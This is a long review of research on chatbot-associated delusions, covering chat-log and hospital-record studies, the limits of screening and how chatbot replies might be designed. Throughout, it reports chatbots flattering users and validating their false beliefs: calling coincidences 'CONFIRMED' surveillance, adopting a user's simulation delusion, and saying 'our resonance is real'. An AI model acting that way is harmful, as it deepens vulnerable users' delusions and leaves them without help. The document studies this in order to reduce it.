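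Neither figure measures how common delusions are. A woman who wrongly concludes that a colleague is in love with her could be counted, even though most such mistakes are not delusions. The figures also count conversations rather than people, and one person may have hundreds of conversations. About 40% of the conversations concerned software, where distortion of any kind was rare. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions.

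Claude most often validated what the user already thought and seldom invented the false belief. The next most common problem was that it made overly precise claims about things it could not know. Users typically asked for validation, received it and built on it, and most of these conversations escalated. Few users tested their beliefs against reality. Simulations of sycophantic chatbots predict this pattern, and it is consistent with all three theories.

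One group of severe cases resembles that of the woman who keeps noticing the number 47. Users told Claude about technical glitches, social media activity and coincidences of timing, and Claude treated them as proof of stalking or surveillance, using words such as "CONFIRMED". Aberrant salience explains well why such trivial events would preoccupy someone. But the transcripts do not show that the events seemed significant before the conversation began, and a person who already feared surveillance for other reasons might also collect such events.

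Other findings are closer to the predictions of predictive processing. False beliefs most often concerned what other people thought or felt, which users can rarely check. This is weak support, because a chatbot cannot know a stranger's thoughts, so almost any confident statement about them counts as distortion. Better support is that users who treated Claude as an authority or were strongly attached to it were more likely to show signs of having adopted a distorted belief or acted against their own values. This fits the theory because such users should give Claude's replies more weight.

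The link between trust and harm could still be partly an artefact. The same model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated both the user's attitude and the distortion from the same text, so an intense conversation might score highly on both. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. Personal crises and dependence on the chatbot were also associated with distortion. These associations don't favour any one theory, because dependence fits what folie à deux suggests, while a crisis could affect salience or belief evaluation.

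### First episodes at Vanderbilt

Hospital records include diagnoses, which chat logs rarely do. In the preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, Bergson and colleagues searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where 215,712 patients received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for terms such as "ChatGPT" and kept patients whose main diagnosis involved psychosis. Three raters then read the notes.

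The researchers found 73 patients and divided them into three groups. In 28, chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis. These 28 made up 0.013% of all the patients in the records, or about 1 in 7,700. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot, and 17 had used one for neutral purposes, such as finding recipes.

*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that 61% of the AI psychosis cases were in a first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of the patients who had delusions about AI. *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Лищук, 2026) reports 17.6% for the neutral users.

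Aberrant salience theory predicts this excess of first episodes. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, gave an explanation similar to the theory's, telling Psychiatric News that these patients are "hungry for answers" about what they are starting to experience. Predictive processing also predicts the excess, because beliefs are easier to change in early psychosis. The strict version of two-factor theory does not predict it, because a lasting impairment should leave someone as vulnerable in a fifth episode as in a first.

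The raters classed 18 of the 28 cases (64%) as amplification. Since 17 patients were in a first episode, at least seven of them were also amplification cases. Their illness had apparently begun before the chatbot made it worse, so a first episode does not mean that the chatbot started the psychosis. The high share of amplification does not favour any of the three theories, because under each one, existing symptoms should make confirming replies more harmful.

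### Other explanations for the excess

Youth could account for some of the difference. The cases were significantly younger than the other patients. University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* cites RAND survey data in which 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 used generative AI for mental health advice. These are also the peak years for psychosis to begin. Young people might therefore make up many of the cases simply because they discuss their problems with chatbots more often.

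The 17 neutral users had also used chatbots, but only three were in a first episode, so chatbot use alone does not explain the excess. However, the neutral users may have used chatbots much less, or for less personal questions. A fairer comparison would match patients by age and by how much they talked to a chatbot about their symptoms.

The numbers are also very small. The comparison with patients who had delusions about AI is between 17 first episodes and eight (p = 0.03). If doctors had recorded one of those 17 as a later episode, the p-value would have been about 0.06, above the usual threshold for significance. The difference from the neutral users is statistically stronger (p = 0.006), but that group is even smaller. The cases also did not differ significantly from the other patients in their history of psychiatric hospital stays. This is a little surprising if so many were in a first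 episode, although some may have been hospitalized earlier for depression or another illness.

Differences in how detailed doctors' notes are could produce the same pattern. Doctors usually take a long history from someone with a first psychosis and may ask what the person was doing in the weeks before. The notes for a patient's tenth admission may cover little more than missed medication. Chatbot use would then appear more often in the records of first-episode patients even if it were equally common in both groups. The raters also had to judge from these notes whether the chatbot had made the patient worse, using a classification that nobody has clinically validated.

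Incomplete notes make the total uncertain too. The figure of 1 in 7,700 leaves out every patient whose doctor did not ask about chatbots or did not write down the answer. But a note that links chatbot use to worsening symptoms may reflect the doctor's suspicion more than the chatbot's effect. In the Harvard Gazette, John Torous says he expected a wave of such patients at his clinic after reading the news but did not see one. His experience fits a low rate, though it is only one psychiatrist's impression.

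Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. About 23 of the study's 40 months fell after the release, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases there. But chatbots were also becoming more popular, and doctors were hearing more about "AI psychosis", so the increase is weak evidence that sycophancy was responsible. It also doesn't help determine which theory explains the harm.

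### Danish psychiatric records

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who first raised the possibility of chatbot-related delusions, and colleagues at Aarhus University searched the Danish records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including variant spellings (Fortune, 2026). The search ran up to June 2025. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that 181 notes about 126 patients mentioned chatbots. For 38 of these patients, the notes were compatible with harm, including 11 whose delusions may have worsened.

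Eleven of 54,000 patients is about 1 in 4,900, close to the Vanderbilt rate despite the different country and method. Both studies suggest that doctors seldom record a harmful link between chatbots and delusions. Neither study measures the risk to regular chatbot users, because the totals include many people who may never have used a chatbot.

The Danish figures also give some reason to consider age as a rival explanation. The median age was 28 both for the 38 patients with possible harm and for all 126 patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot. Youth may therefore have more to do with which patients use chatbots, or tell their doctors about it, than with which of them come to harm. However, the 38 are part of the 126, and most of the harms were not delusions.

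Notes about possible harm became more frequent over time. Østergaard told NR Times (*AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*) that greater staff awareness probably explained part of the increase, but he also thinks many cases remain undetected. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he argues that chatbot use appears to consolidate grandiose delusions and paranoia. That would be amplification, which all three theories allow. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from describing individual cases in detail, so the published results cannot show whether Danish patients in a first episode were also at greater risk.

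Researchers could get better evidence by comparing patients' chat logs with their medical histories date by date. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that psychiatrists at UCSF and Stanford are studying patients' logs but do not yet know whether heavy chatbot use leads to the illness or follows from it. Such logs might also distinguish between the two theories that predict an excess of first episodes. Signs that coincidences were already troubling patients before a chatbot explained what they meant would favour aberrant salience. Predictive processing would gain support if patients' beliefs instead grew stronger as they came to trust the chatbot, without any earlier sense that ordinary events had become significant.

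## Screening: whom and what to look for

Chat logs and hospital notes mostly describe people after something has gone wrong. Screening means looking for signs of risk earlier, but the three theories differ on which signs matter, and none comes with a ready-made test. Researchers would have to turn each theory's predictions into questions or measurements, then check that these identify users who become delusional without flagging many who don't.

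### Signs that follow from each theory

Screening based on two-factor theory would look at how a person responds to evidence against a belief. A clinician could ask the man with the crackling wall how sure he is about the microphone, have someone inspect the wall again, and repeat the question. If the inspection found nothing and his answer fell only from 70% to 65%, his belief evaluation may be weak. His messages to the chatbot might show the same sign, for instance if he mentions the inspection once and then asks how an inspector could miss a modern microphone. But the chat log is a poorer test than the interview, because the chatbot may have explained the result away before he weighed it himself.

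In the aberrant salience theory, risk comes and goes, so a single test would often miss it. The useful signs are changes such as less sleep, more messages at night, and a sudden rise in talk of coincidences or of signs meant for the user. For example, a platform could notice that a woman who normally stops writing at eleven has been writing at four in the morning all week and keeps mentioning the number 47. A new baby or a night shift would explain the hours, but not why she keeps mentioning the number. According to *Experimental Sleep Deprivation Results in Diminished Perceptual Stability Independently of Psychosis Proneness*, sleep loss makes perception less stable even in people who are not prone to psychosis. A sleepless week may therefore matter even in someone with no history of odd beliefs.

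In predictive processing, the warning sign is conviction that grows when the person has learned nothing new. For example, a woman might rate her manager's hostility at 5 on Monday and 7 on Friday, after only discussing the same meeting with a chatbot again. Her rating could also stay at 5 but become much harder to shift, so a clinician should also ask what would change her mind. Growing trust in a single source is another sign. For example, she might now check her sister's claims with the chatbot, when she used to do the reverse.

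*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of cases and commentary, lists people as vulnerable if they have a bias against disconfirming evidence, aberrant salience, impaired reality testing or few social contacts. The list covers much of what the theories predict, but it comes from expert commentary, not a study that followed users to see who became ill.

### The base-rate problem

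A screening test's sensitivity is the share of affected people it flags, and its specificity is the share of unaffected people it does not flag. The chance that a flagged person is affected depends on both figures and on how common the condition is, which is called the base rate.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users, so Augustin and colleagues put this at half a million people.

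Suppose a company applies a test with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity to a million users. About 700 are affected, and the test flags 630 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,300, which is 9,993 people. Only about 6% of the flagged users are true cases. Bayes' rule gives the same answer as odds:

0.0007/0.9993 × 0.90/0.01 ≈ 0.063

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely help, because the false flags would still outnumber the true ones by 14 to 1. For half of the flagged users to be true cases, the test could wrongly flag only 630 people in the million, which requires a specificity of about 99.94%.

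The same test does far better in a clinic where 10% of patients are affected. Among 1,000 patients, it would flag 90 correctly and 9 wrongly, so about 91% of those flagged would be true cases. But 10% is realistic only for some clinics and some conditions. In a service for people with suspected psychosis, more than 10% would have psychosis of some kind. If the test screened for psychosis that a chatbot had made worse, only about 1% of flagged patients would be true cases at the Vanderbilt rate of about 1 in 7,700, which is probably an undercount.

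OpenAI's 0.07% estimate is uncertain. The company warns that small differences in measurement can change it considerably, and Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, point out that nobody outside the company has verified the programs that produce such estimates. If OpenAI's system had simply flagged 0.07% of users, with a specificity of 99.95%, about 0.05% of users would have been flagged wrongly, and the true share would be nearer 0.02%. Any cases the system missed would make the true share higher.

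### Questionnaires and reasoning tests

The Peters Delusions Inventory asks the general public about delusion-like ideas, with questions such as "Do you ever feel as if there is a conspiracy against you?" Those who answer yes rate how distressing the idea is, how much they think about it and how firmly they believe it. Preti, Siddi and Petretto (2007), in *The psychometric discriminative properties of the Peters et al Delusions Inventory*, gave it to 81 patients with psychotic disorders and 210 apparently healthy people. With a cut-off of 8, it had 74% sensitivity and 79% specificity. They expected 96% of people below the cut-off in the general population to be free of psychosis. That figure is little evidence that the inventory is useful for screening a population in which 0.07% of people are affected, because declaring everyone healthy would be right 99.93% of the time.

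One of the 29 true-or-false questions in the Aberrant Salience Inventory closely matches the theory's central idea: "Do certain trivial things ever suddenly seem especially important or significant to you?" But questions like this do little to identify people with psychosis. *Psychometric investigation of the French version of the Aberrant Salience Inventory (ASI)* (Golay, Laloyaux and colleagues, 2020) compared 282 people from the general population with 150 psychiatric patients. Scores on the group of questions about significance and emotion hardly differed between people with psychosis, other patients and the public. Only the questions about heightened thinking, such as feeling close to the peak of one's intellectual powers, distinguished people with psychosis from everyone else, with 58% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The inventory also covers whether people "ever" have these experiences,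 although according to the theory the danger lies in a recent change.

Short questionnaires can screen for the prodrome, the mild symptoms that can precede psychosis. The 16-item Prodromal Questionnaire (PQ-16) covers experiences such as hearing whispers or seeing special meanings in shop windows, and six or more count as a positive result. *Neurophysiology for Detection of High Risk for Psychosis* gives its sensitivity and specificity as 87% each among people seeking psychiatric help. *Using Online Screening in the General Population to Detect Participants* reports a specificity of only 44% when researchers offered it online to the general population as well as through clinics, which means that more than half of the people who were not at high risk got a positive result. Chatbot users in general probably resemble the online group more than the people seeking help.

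Moving the cut-off does not solve this. Among Chinese students, *Cortical Complexity in People at Ultra-High-Risk for Psychosis Moderated by Childhood Trauma* reports a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 73% with a cut-off of 9. *Psychotic-Like Experiences* reports that the PQ-16 cannot separate people at high risk from people who already have psychosis. According to the same review, another questionnaire, the Self-Screen Prodrome, distinguishes psychiatric outpatients from healthy people with 91% specificity, but its short scale for distinguishing psychosis or high risk from other disorders has a specificity of only 39%. It is evidently easier to detect that someone is unwell than to detect psychosis in particular.

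Tests of reasoning would suit two-factor theory best. The closest questionnaire to a measure of belief evaluation is the Beck Cognitive Insight Scale, on which people rate how open they are to being wrong and how certain they are of their own judgements. *Assessing cognitive insight in nonpsychiatric individuals and outpatients with schizophrenia in Taiwan* reports 87% sensitivity and 51% specificity, but only 60 of its 118 patients scored below the cut-off, so for a psychosis screen the two figures are reversed. The scale would identify about 51% of patients and wrongly flag about 13% of other people. The beads task does worse, according to pooled figures from Dudley and colleagues.

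The last two columns of this table give the share of flagged people who would be true cases at two base rates.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | If 10% are affected | If 0.07% are affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters Delusions Inventory | 74% | 79% | 28% | 0.25% |
| Aberrant Salience Inventory, heightened thinking | 58% | 70% | 18% | 0.14% |
| PQ-16, people seeking help | 87% | 87% | 43% | 0.47% |
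| PQ-16, online | 81% | 44% | 14% | 0.10% |
| Beck Cognitive Insight Scale | 51% | 87% | 31% | 0.28% |
| Beads task, one or two beads | 48% | 71% | 16% | 0.12% |
| Invented test from the example above | 90% | 99% | 91% | 5.9% |

The final column is a little unfair to the PQ-16, which screens for clinical high risk, a much more common state than psychosis. *Screening the Community for Individuals at Clinical High Risk (CHR) for Psychosis*, a São Paulo study, assumed that 7% of the population were at high risk. At that rate, about 1 in 10 people who screened positive online would be at high risk, and most of those would never become psychotic.

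None of these studies tested whether a score predicts which chatbot users develop delusions. They compared the scores of people who were already ill or at high risk with those of people who were not. If people with no sign of illness can become delusional through months of chatbot replies that confirm their beliefs, a questionnaire given beforehand could miss them.

### Automated reading of conversations

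Companies hold the conversations, which give them more information than a questionnaire would. OpenAI says its system checks for signs of psychosis and mania and for less severe signals such as isolated delusions. ChatGPT also moves some sensitive conversations to safer models and suggests breaks during long sessions. The company also checks for emotional reliance, such as attachment to the chatbot at the expense of real relationships, and estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show it. Growing reliance is closer to what a researcher using predictive processing would measure, though a person can be fond of a chatbot without believing everything it generates.

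OpenAI gives no sensitivity or specificity for any of this. It acknowledges that finding a useful share of the dangerous conversations means accepting some false alarms. The clinicians it consulted agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were appropriate, but they did not judge whether the users were ill.

Independent researchers have published more about accuracy. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.566 between their program and human raters, and 0.613 among the raters themselves. The program therefore agreed with the raters almost as well as they agreed with each other, but the raters often disagreed. Moore and colleagues built the program to describe logs from users who had already come to harm,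 and state that it is not meant to detect delusional conversations in general.

Screening single messages makes the base-rate problem worse. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a screen with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be right about fewer than 1 in 100 of the messages it flagged. A healthy person who sent 100 messages in a week would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent. A screening program therefore has to consider how a conversation develops, which all three theories also support.

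*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) argues that many existing tests cannot detect gradual deterioration. It tested 15 language models on the same scripted 30-message conversation, in which a simulated user moves from mildly strange experiences to psychotic ideas, and it suggests that sufficiently sensitive models could help detect psychosis early. Real users may deteriorate less neatly than the script. Because the only script is about someone becoming ill, the test also cannot show how often the models would wrongly flag someone who is well.

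A company can also screen its chatbot instead of its users. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests chatbots on long conversations taken from real users and finds that current models still show behaviours typical of delusional spirals. Screening the chatbot is much more practical because the company can read a reply and see whether it endorsed a claim about hidden microphones, but can only guess whether a user it has never met has a delusion. Mistakes also do less damage, because no user is labelled delusional.

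### One check or many

Repeating a test can increase or reduce false positives, depending on how the company combines the results. If the company checked every user weekly with 99% specificity and acted on any positive result, it would wrongly flag about 41% of healthy users within a year, assuming independent errors. If it instead required two positive results in a row, specificity would rise to 99.99% and sensitivity would fall to 81%. About 85% of flagged users would then be true cases.

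That second figure is too optimistic, because the errors would not be independent. A novelist writing about telepathy would trigger the program every week. If half of the false flags came from people like her, who always test positive, only about 10% of the users with two positive results would be true cases.

Comparing users with their own past behaviour avoids part of this problem. A novelist who has always written about telepathy or a night nurse who has always written at four in the morning would show no change, but someone in the first week of a psychosis might. Aberrant salience and predictive processing both support this check, since the first concerns a change of state and the second a rise in conviction or trust. Two-factor theory supports it less when the impairment is lasting, although a new strange experience could still appear as a change. The drawback is that a company has to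 keep and analyse a long record of each user's behaviour.

### Believers and other people who are well

Religious and spiritual users are among those these tests would most often flag by mistake. *Delusional ideation in religious and psychotic populations* (Peters, Day and colleagues, 1999) compared Druids and Hare Krishnas with psychotic inpatients who had delusions. The groups did not differ in how many items of the delusions inventory they endorsed or in how firmly they believed them, but the Druids and Hare Krishnas were much less distressed and thought about the ideas less. Ordinary Christians scored no higher than people without a religion.

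The PQ-16 has the same weakness. In *Psychotic-like experiences in non-clinical subgroups with and without specific beliefs*, Hinterbuchinger, Koch and colleagues (2023) recruited 43 people with esoteric beliefs, many of them at a fair in Vienna. Their average score was 6.86, above the usual cut-off of 6, while churchgoers averaged 3.38 and sceptics 3.43. The esoteric believers were no more distressed by the experiences they reported than the other groups. Hearing voices is also fairly common in people who are well. In *Affective reactions to auditory hallucinations in psychotic, evangelical and control groups*, Davies, Griffin and Vice (2001) found that 27% of a control group and 59% of evangelical Christians had heard a voice when nobody was there, and the evangelicals mostly found it a positive experience.

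These results suggest asking how much an idea distresses someone as well as how odd it is. *The neurobiology of schizotypy* also uses distress to distinguish clinical delusions from harmless odd beliefs. But this advice could fail badly for chatbot users. The man who took psilocybin was euphoric when he asked ChatGPT whether he had completed life, and he might have reported no distress. Preoccupation, lost sleep and neglected work would be better signs of grandiose delusions. Conviction alone is a poor sign because healthy believers also hold their ideas firmly, but a steep rise in conviction over a few weeks would be more informative.

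### Privacy, stigma and consent

In Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026), the psychiatrist Tom Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, says that people often tell chatbots things they fear other people would judge them for. If users knew that a program was assessing their sanity, some would stop confiding, and those with the most to hide might stop first. The conversations also contain information about relatives and colleagues who never gave their consent.

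A chatbot user may not realise that a company is looking for signs of psychosis, whereas someone who fills in a questionnaire at a clinic knows what it is for and has a clinician to explain the result. If a user who already believes he is being monitored discovers secret screening, he will learn that he is partly right, so the screening could supply evidence for the delusions it was meant to detect. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* recommends that platforms look for very intensive use and explain when and why their safeguards come on. Explaining the safeguards is sensible partly because of this risk.

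How accurate a flag needs to be depends on how the company responds to it. If 94 of every 100 flagged users are well, a company could still justify suggesting that they take a break, since the suggestion would do them almost no harm. But it could not justify telling their families or the police, or keeping a record that an insurer or employer might later obtain.

### What clinicians should ask

Clinicians see patients with a higher base rate of delusions, have their consent and can ask follow-up questions, but they often don't know that a patient uses a chatbot. In a survey by the American Psychological Association, 77% of US psychologists said their patients used AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. Yet *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that psychiatric patients seldom tell their clinicians about it. ADAA, an American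 association concerned with anxiety and depression, reports that many clinicians who did ask left out basic questions about how much patients used AI and in what pattern.

Shaddy Saba and William Weeks recommended in JAMA Psychiatry that therapists routinely ask patients about chatbot use, without judgement. Saba suggests mentioning that many people now use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support, then asking whether the patient has tried it. Shah and Morrin would also ask which models the patient uses, what for, how often, and how this affects work and relationships.

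Augustin and colleagues advise asking patients with unusual beliefs or a first psychosis how long and how intensively they use a chatbot, how attached they are to it, whether they talk to it through the night, and whether they have told it beliefs that they have told nobody else. The last question is particularly useful because nobody has challenged a belief shared only with the chatbot. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* also recommends asking whether use clusters around insomnia, intoxication or severe stress, the temporary conditions relevant to the aberrant salience theory.

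*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest set of questions. AWARE stands for AI use, why, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. Several of the questions happen to suit a particular theory. Asking how patients decide whether a chatbot's answer is accurate bears on belief evaluation, and asking how AI has changed their sleep bears on salience. For predictive processing, the most important question would be how they decide when to trust AI and when to trust other people. Hudon and colleagues stress that nobody has validated the framework and that it is a guide to interviewing, not a screening test. It therefore has no accuracy figures, and a worrying answer should lead to an ordinary psychiatric assessment.

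A patient's own account is also limited, because people may not notice a program's influence, as Glickman and Sharot found. With the patient's permission, a clinician can read some of the conversations, starting with the earliest mention of the belief. They may show whether coincidences already troubled the patient, whether anyone offered contrary evidence, and how it was received.

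## How a chatbot should respond

A chatbot has to reply to a worrying message at once, without knowing whether the user is ill, whereas a clinician usually reads the conversation weeks later. Suppose a man writes at two in the morning, "The number plates are messages for me." For several days he has been noticing his initials and his late father's year of birth on passing cars. He is frightened, but he also feels close to understanding something important. Each of the three theories suggests a different way to answer him.

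### Three replies to one message

According to two-factor theory, the man's belief evaluation may be too weak to reject the idea, so the chatbot should supply the missing check. It would ask what else could explain the plates, and what he would expect to see if they were not messages. It could also help him work out how often coincidences happen. If he passes 500 cars a day, and 1 plate in 100 contains a combination that matters to him, the probability of seeing at least one in a day is

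1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

He can therefore expect to see one almost every day even if nobody is sending him anything, so seeing one is hardly any evidence of a sender. The chatbot should not elaborate on the idea, for instance by suggesting who the sender might be, because that would give him another explanation to reject.

According to the aberrant salience theory, the problem is that the plates feel important, so the reply should be short and calm, and should address the feeling without giving the plates any meaning. The chatbot might write, "That sounds frightening, and you must be tired. After several bad nights, ordinary things can start to stand out. Could you try to rest now, and is there someone you could talk to in the morning?"

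In predictive processing, the main concern is how much weight the man gives to the chatbot's replies. The chatbot might write, "I can't see the cars and I only know what you have told me, so please don't rely on my opinion alone. Has anyone you trust seen them too?" If he brings up the plates again the next night, the chatbot should remind him that they have already discussed the plates, so that he does not count a second reply as new evidence. It should disagree gently to avoid losing his trust.

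None of these replies tells the man that his initials are significant, and a single reply could acknowledge his fear, mention sleep, offer coincidence as an explanation and suggest that he talk to someone he trusts. The policies conflict more as the conversation continues.

### Where the policies conflict

Asking for evidence can make the plates seem more important. If the chatbot asks the man what would count against his idea, he may spend the next morning watching traffic, and each match may feel too meaningful to be chance. A similar problem arose in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), which tested five chatbots on a fictional user called Lee, who believed reality was a computer simulation. With no earlier conversation, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rejected the belief but suggested perceptual tests that could disprove it. Someone committed to the belief could easily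 read the results as confirmation.

Stating uncertainty can also backfire, because a person looking for a hidden meaning may take "I can't be sure" as a partial yes. In the same tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received a message that declared love for it and asked whether it felt the same. Claude replied that it could not give a confident yes or no. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that this caution may come from Anthropic's guidance, which allows Claude to acknowledge uncertainty about consciousness. In the number plate case, the chatbot should express uncertainty only about what is in doubt. It does not know which cars the man saw, but it knows that they had those plates long before they happened to pass him.

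A warm reply may help the man accept a correction, but it also makes the chatbot's mistakes more convincing, and an emotional reply could make the moment feel more significant.

The chatbot could resolve some of these conflicts by responding differently at different times. At two in the morning, it could keep its reply short and encourage sleep. If the man is calmer when he brings up the plates again in the daytime, it could ask about alternatives and go through the arithmetic, stopping if he starts to collect examples. This order is based on the theories rather than on trial evidence.

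### What trials of therapy suggest

The reply based on two-factor theory resembles cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, in which a therapist and patient examine the evidence for a belief and consider other explanations. The therapy's benefits are modest. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Sameer Jauhar and colleagues found that it reduced symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations by about a quarter of a standard deviation overall, but by less than a tenth in trials whose assessors did not know which treatment each patient had received.

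Metacognitive training teaches patients about reasoning biases such as jumping to conclusions, often in groups and with neutral examples. In 2022, Penney and colleagues pooled 43 studies and found that the training reduced delusions but had much less effect on the biases it targets. It may therefore work partly by means other than reducing those biases.

SlowMo is a therapy for paranoia that combines therapist sessions with an app that prompts people to slow down and consider other explanations. A 2021 trial by Philippa Garety and colleagues enrolled 361 people with long-lasting paranoia. About half received eight sessions plus usual care, and the rest received usual care alone. After 12 weeks, paranoia was 0.30 standard deviations lower in the SlowMo group. At 24 weeks, the trial's main endpoint, the difference was 0.20 and not statistically significant. These results support asking about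 alternatives, but they came from trained therapists working with patients who had agreed to treatment, so one careful reply from a chatbot would probably achieve less.

The advice not to contradict delusions directly has weaker support than its popularity suggests. In *Resist the Negation Reflex* (2016), Kyle Arnold and Julia Vakhrusheva argue that contradicting a delusion can provoke reactance, in which people defend a belief because they feel pressed to give it up. They are writing about therapy and did not test the argument in a trial. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues describe similar clinical guidance, called non-collusive empathy, in which the clinician acknowledges the patient's experience without agreeing with the delusion, and turns the conversation towards coping, safety and professional help. They cite research on psychiatrists in acute care, who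 asked about patients' beliefs but questioned those beliefs only cautiously, for fear of making patients defensive.

This describes what experienced psychiatrists do, but it doesn't establish that gentle disagreement changes more minds. Patients in the experiment on historical dates readily accepted contradiction, so contradicting someone may fail mainly when the belief matters to them or when they distrust whoever is contradicting them.

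### Why acknowledging distress is not enough

Aquilina and colleagues also ran something close to a test of these policies. They created 30 fictional users based on case reports and had a language model play each of them in 16-turn conversations with six chatbots. The users grew more distressed as the conversation went on, and in the last four turns they talked about self-harm, suicide or hurting someone else. Each conversation was run both with a user who also had a delusion and with one who was only distressed.

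The chatbots detected distress about equally often in both versions but directed deluded users to help up to 4.5 times less often. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 validated the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller open models. The failures came from accepting more and more of the user's premises, not from sympathy with the user's feelings. A chatbot can therefore be kind to the man who reads number plates as messages without agreeing with him.

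In a further test, the chatbot completed an extra step before each reply. When it assessed how distressed the user was, it confirmed delusions as often as without the step, and any other gain in safety disappeared in the delusional conversations. When it instead assessed whether the user was deluded and drafted guidance on how to reply, it confirmed delusions less often, but it still directed deluded users to help less often than users who were only distressed.

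These results suggest that weaker models need to examine the belief as well as the feeling, so a reply based on aberrant salience alone is not enough. But the better method depends on the model detecting the delusion, which the models that most needed help did unreliably. The study also measured only the replies, not their effect, so a reply that scores well could still fail to reassure a real person.

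### Obvious and disguised delusions

In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (JAMA Psychiatry, March 2026), Elaine Shen and colleagues gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 single messages containing psychotic symptoms and 79 ordinary ones. Clinicians rated the replies blind. The odds of an inappropriate reply were about 26 times as high for psychotic messages as for ordinary ones with the free version, and about 8.5 times as high with GPT-5, then the default for paying users. Grandiose or disorganised messages drew worse replies than delusional ones, which is a particular concern for people in a manic state.

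The estimates are imprecise, and the study took place in August 2025, before OpenAI changed how ChatGPT handles such messages. According to JAMA Network's news release on the study, people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor. If so, the people most at risk may depend on the version that did worst.

A message about number plates is fairly easy to recognise as a possible delusion, but a man who asks how to trace the owners of ten cars may have the same delusion and give no sign of it. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) compared open and disguised delusions by writing 16 conversations of 12 turns each. The user stated the delusion and any harmful intention openly in half of the conversations, and hid them behind plausible requests in the other half.

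Across eight models, replies averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 (challenging the delusion) to 2 (amplifying it). The models did significantly worse when users disguised their delusions, and in 40% of all conversations they never suggested getting help. The policies in this section all depend on the chatbot noticing that something is wrong, so they may all fail when a user's delusion is hidden behind a polite request.

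The models were least likely to suggest help for delusions of reference, the kind in the number-plate message. They suggested it an average of 0.69 times out of a possible 6, compared with 3.16 for romantic delusions. They also confirmed delusions of reference less than the other kinds, so perhaps they treated them as curiosities rather than signs of illness. But only four of the scenarios concerned delusions of reference, so the difference could come from those particular stories.

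### Delusions that develop over a month

Claude Sonnet 4 did best of the eight models that Au Yeung and colleagues tested in 12-turn conversations. But it never identified the problem in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, in which Anna Sterna and colleagues had a simulated user deteriorate over 30 daily messages. Neither did DeepSeek-V3 or two Gemini 2.5 models. As the user got worse, all four offered more emotional support but never treated his ideas as possible symptoms. A model can evidently do well in a short conversation and still miss a slower decline.

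Chatbots that recognized the problem did not always give useful advice. GPT-5.1 Instant began to describe the user's experiences in clinical terms on day 7, and GPT-5.1 Thinking on day 14, but neither ever suggested that he take a break from the chatbot. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested a break on 23 of the 30 days while still offering plenty of emotional support. According to predictive processing, this advice matters because the user had come to treat the chatbot as an ally. If it tells him that he may be ill but remains his main confidant, he still has no independent source of information.

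### What a chatbot does with a long history

Nicholls and colleagues tested five chatbots using a conversation in which an earlier GPT-5 model had encouraged Lee's delusion. The chatbots received none of the conversation, its first 50 turns, or all 116 turns, and then replied to a set of test messages. Human raters scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full conversation. GPT-5.2's fell from 0.33 with no history to 0.04 with 50 turns, and Claude Opus 4.5 also became more protective. GPT-4o adopted the delusion, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 used it as evidence that Lee was unwell.

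Gemini 3 Pro failed in a less obvious way. It urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilisers, but told him they would protect his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. This is like telling the man with the number plates to sleep so that he can read the messages more clearly. The advice to sleep is good, but the reason given for it confirms the delusion. If he later decided that the messages meant he should stay awake, he would have no reason left to follow the advice.

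In its best replies, Claude stopped the conversation, admitted that it had been wrong to go along with the story, and directed Lee to other people. This makes sense under predictive processing, because telling the user why the chatbot has changed its position avoids an abrupt contradiction. But Claude sometimes slipped, and in one reply it told Lee that "our resonance is real".

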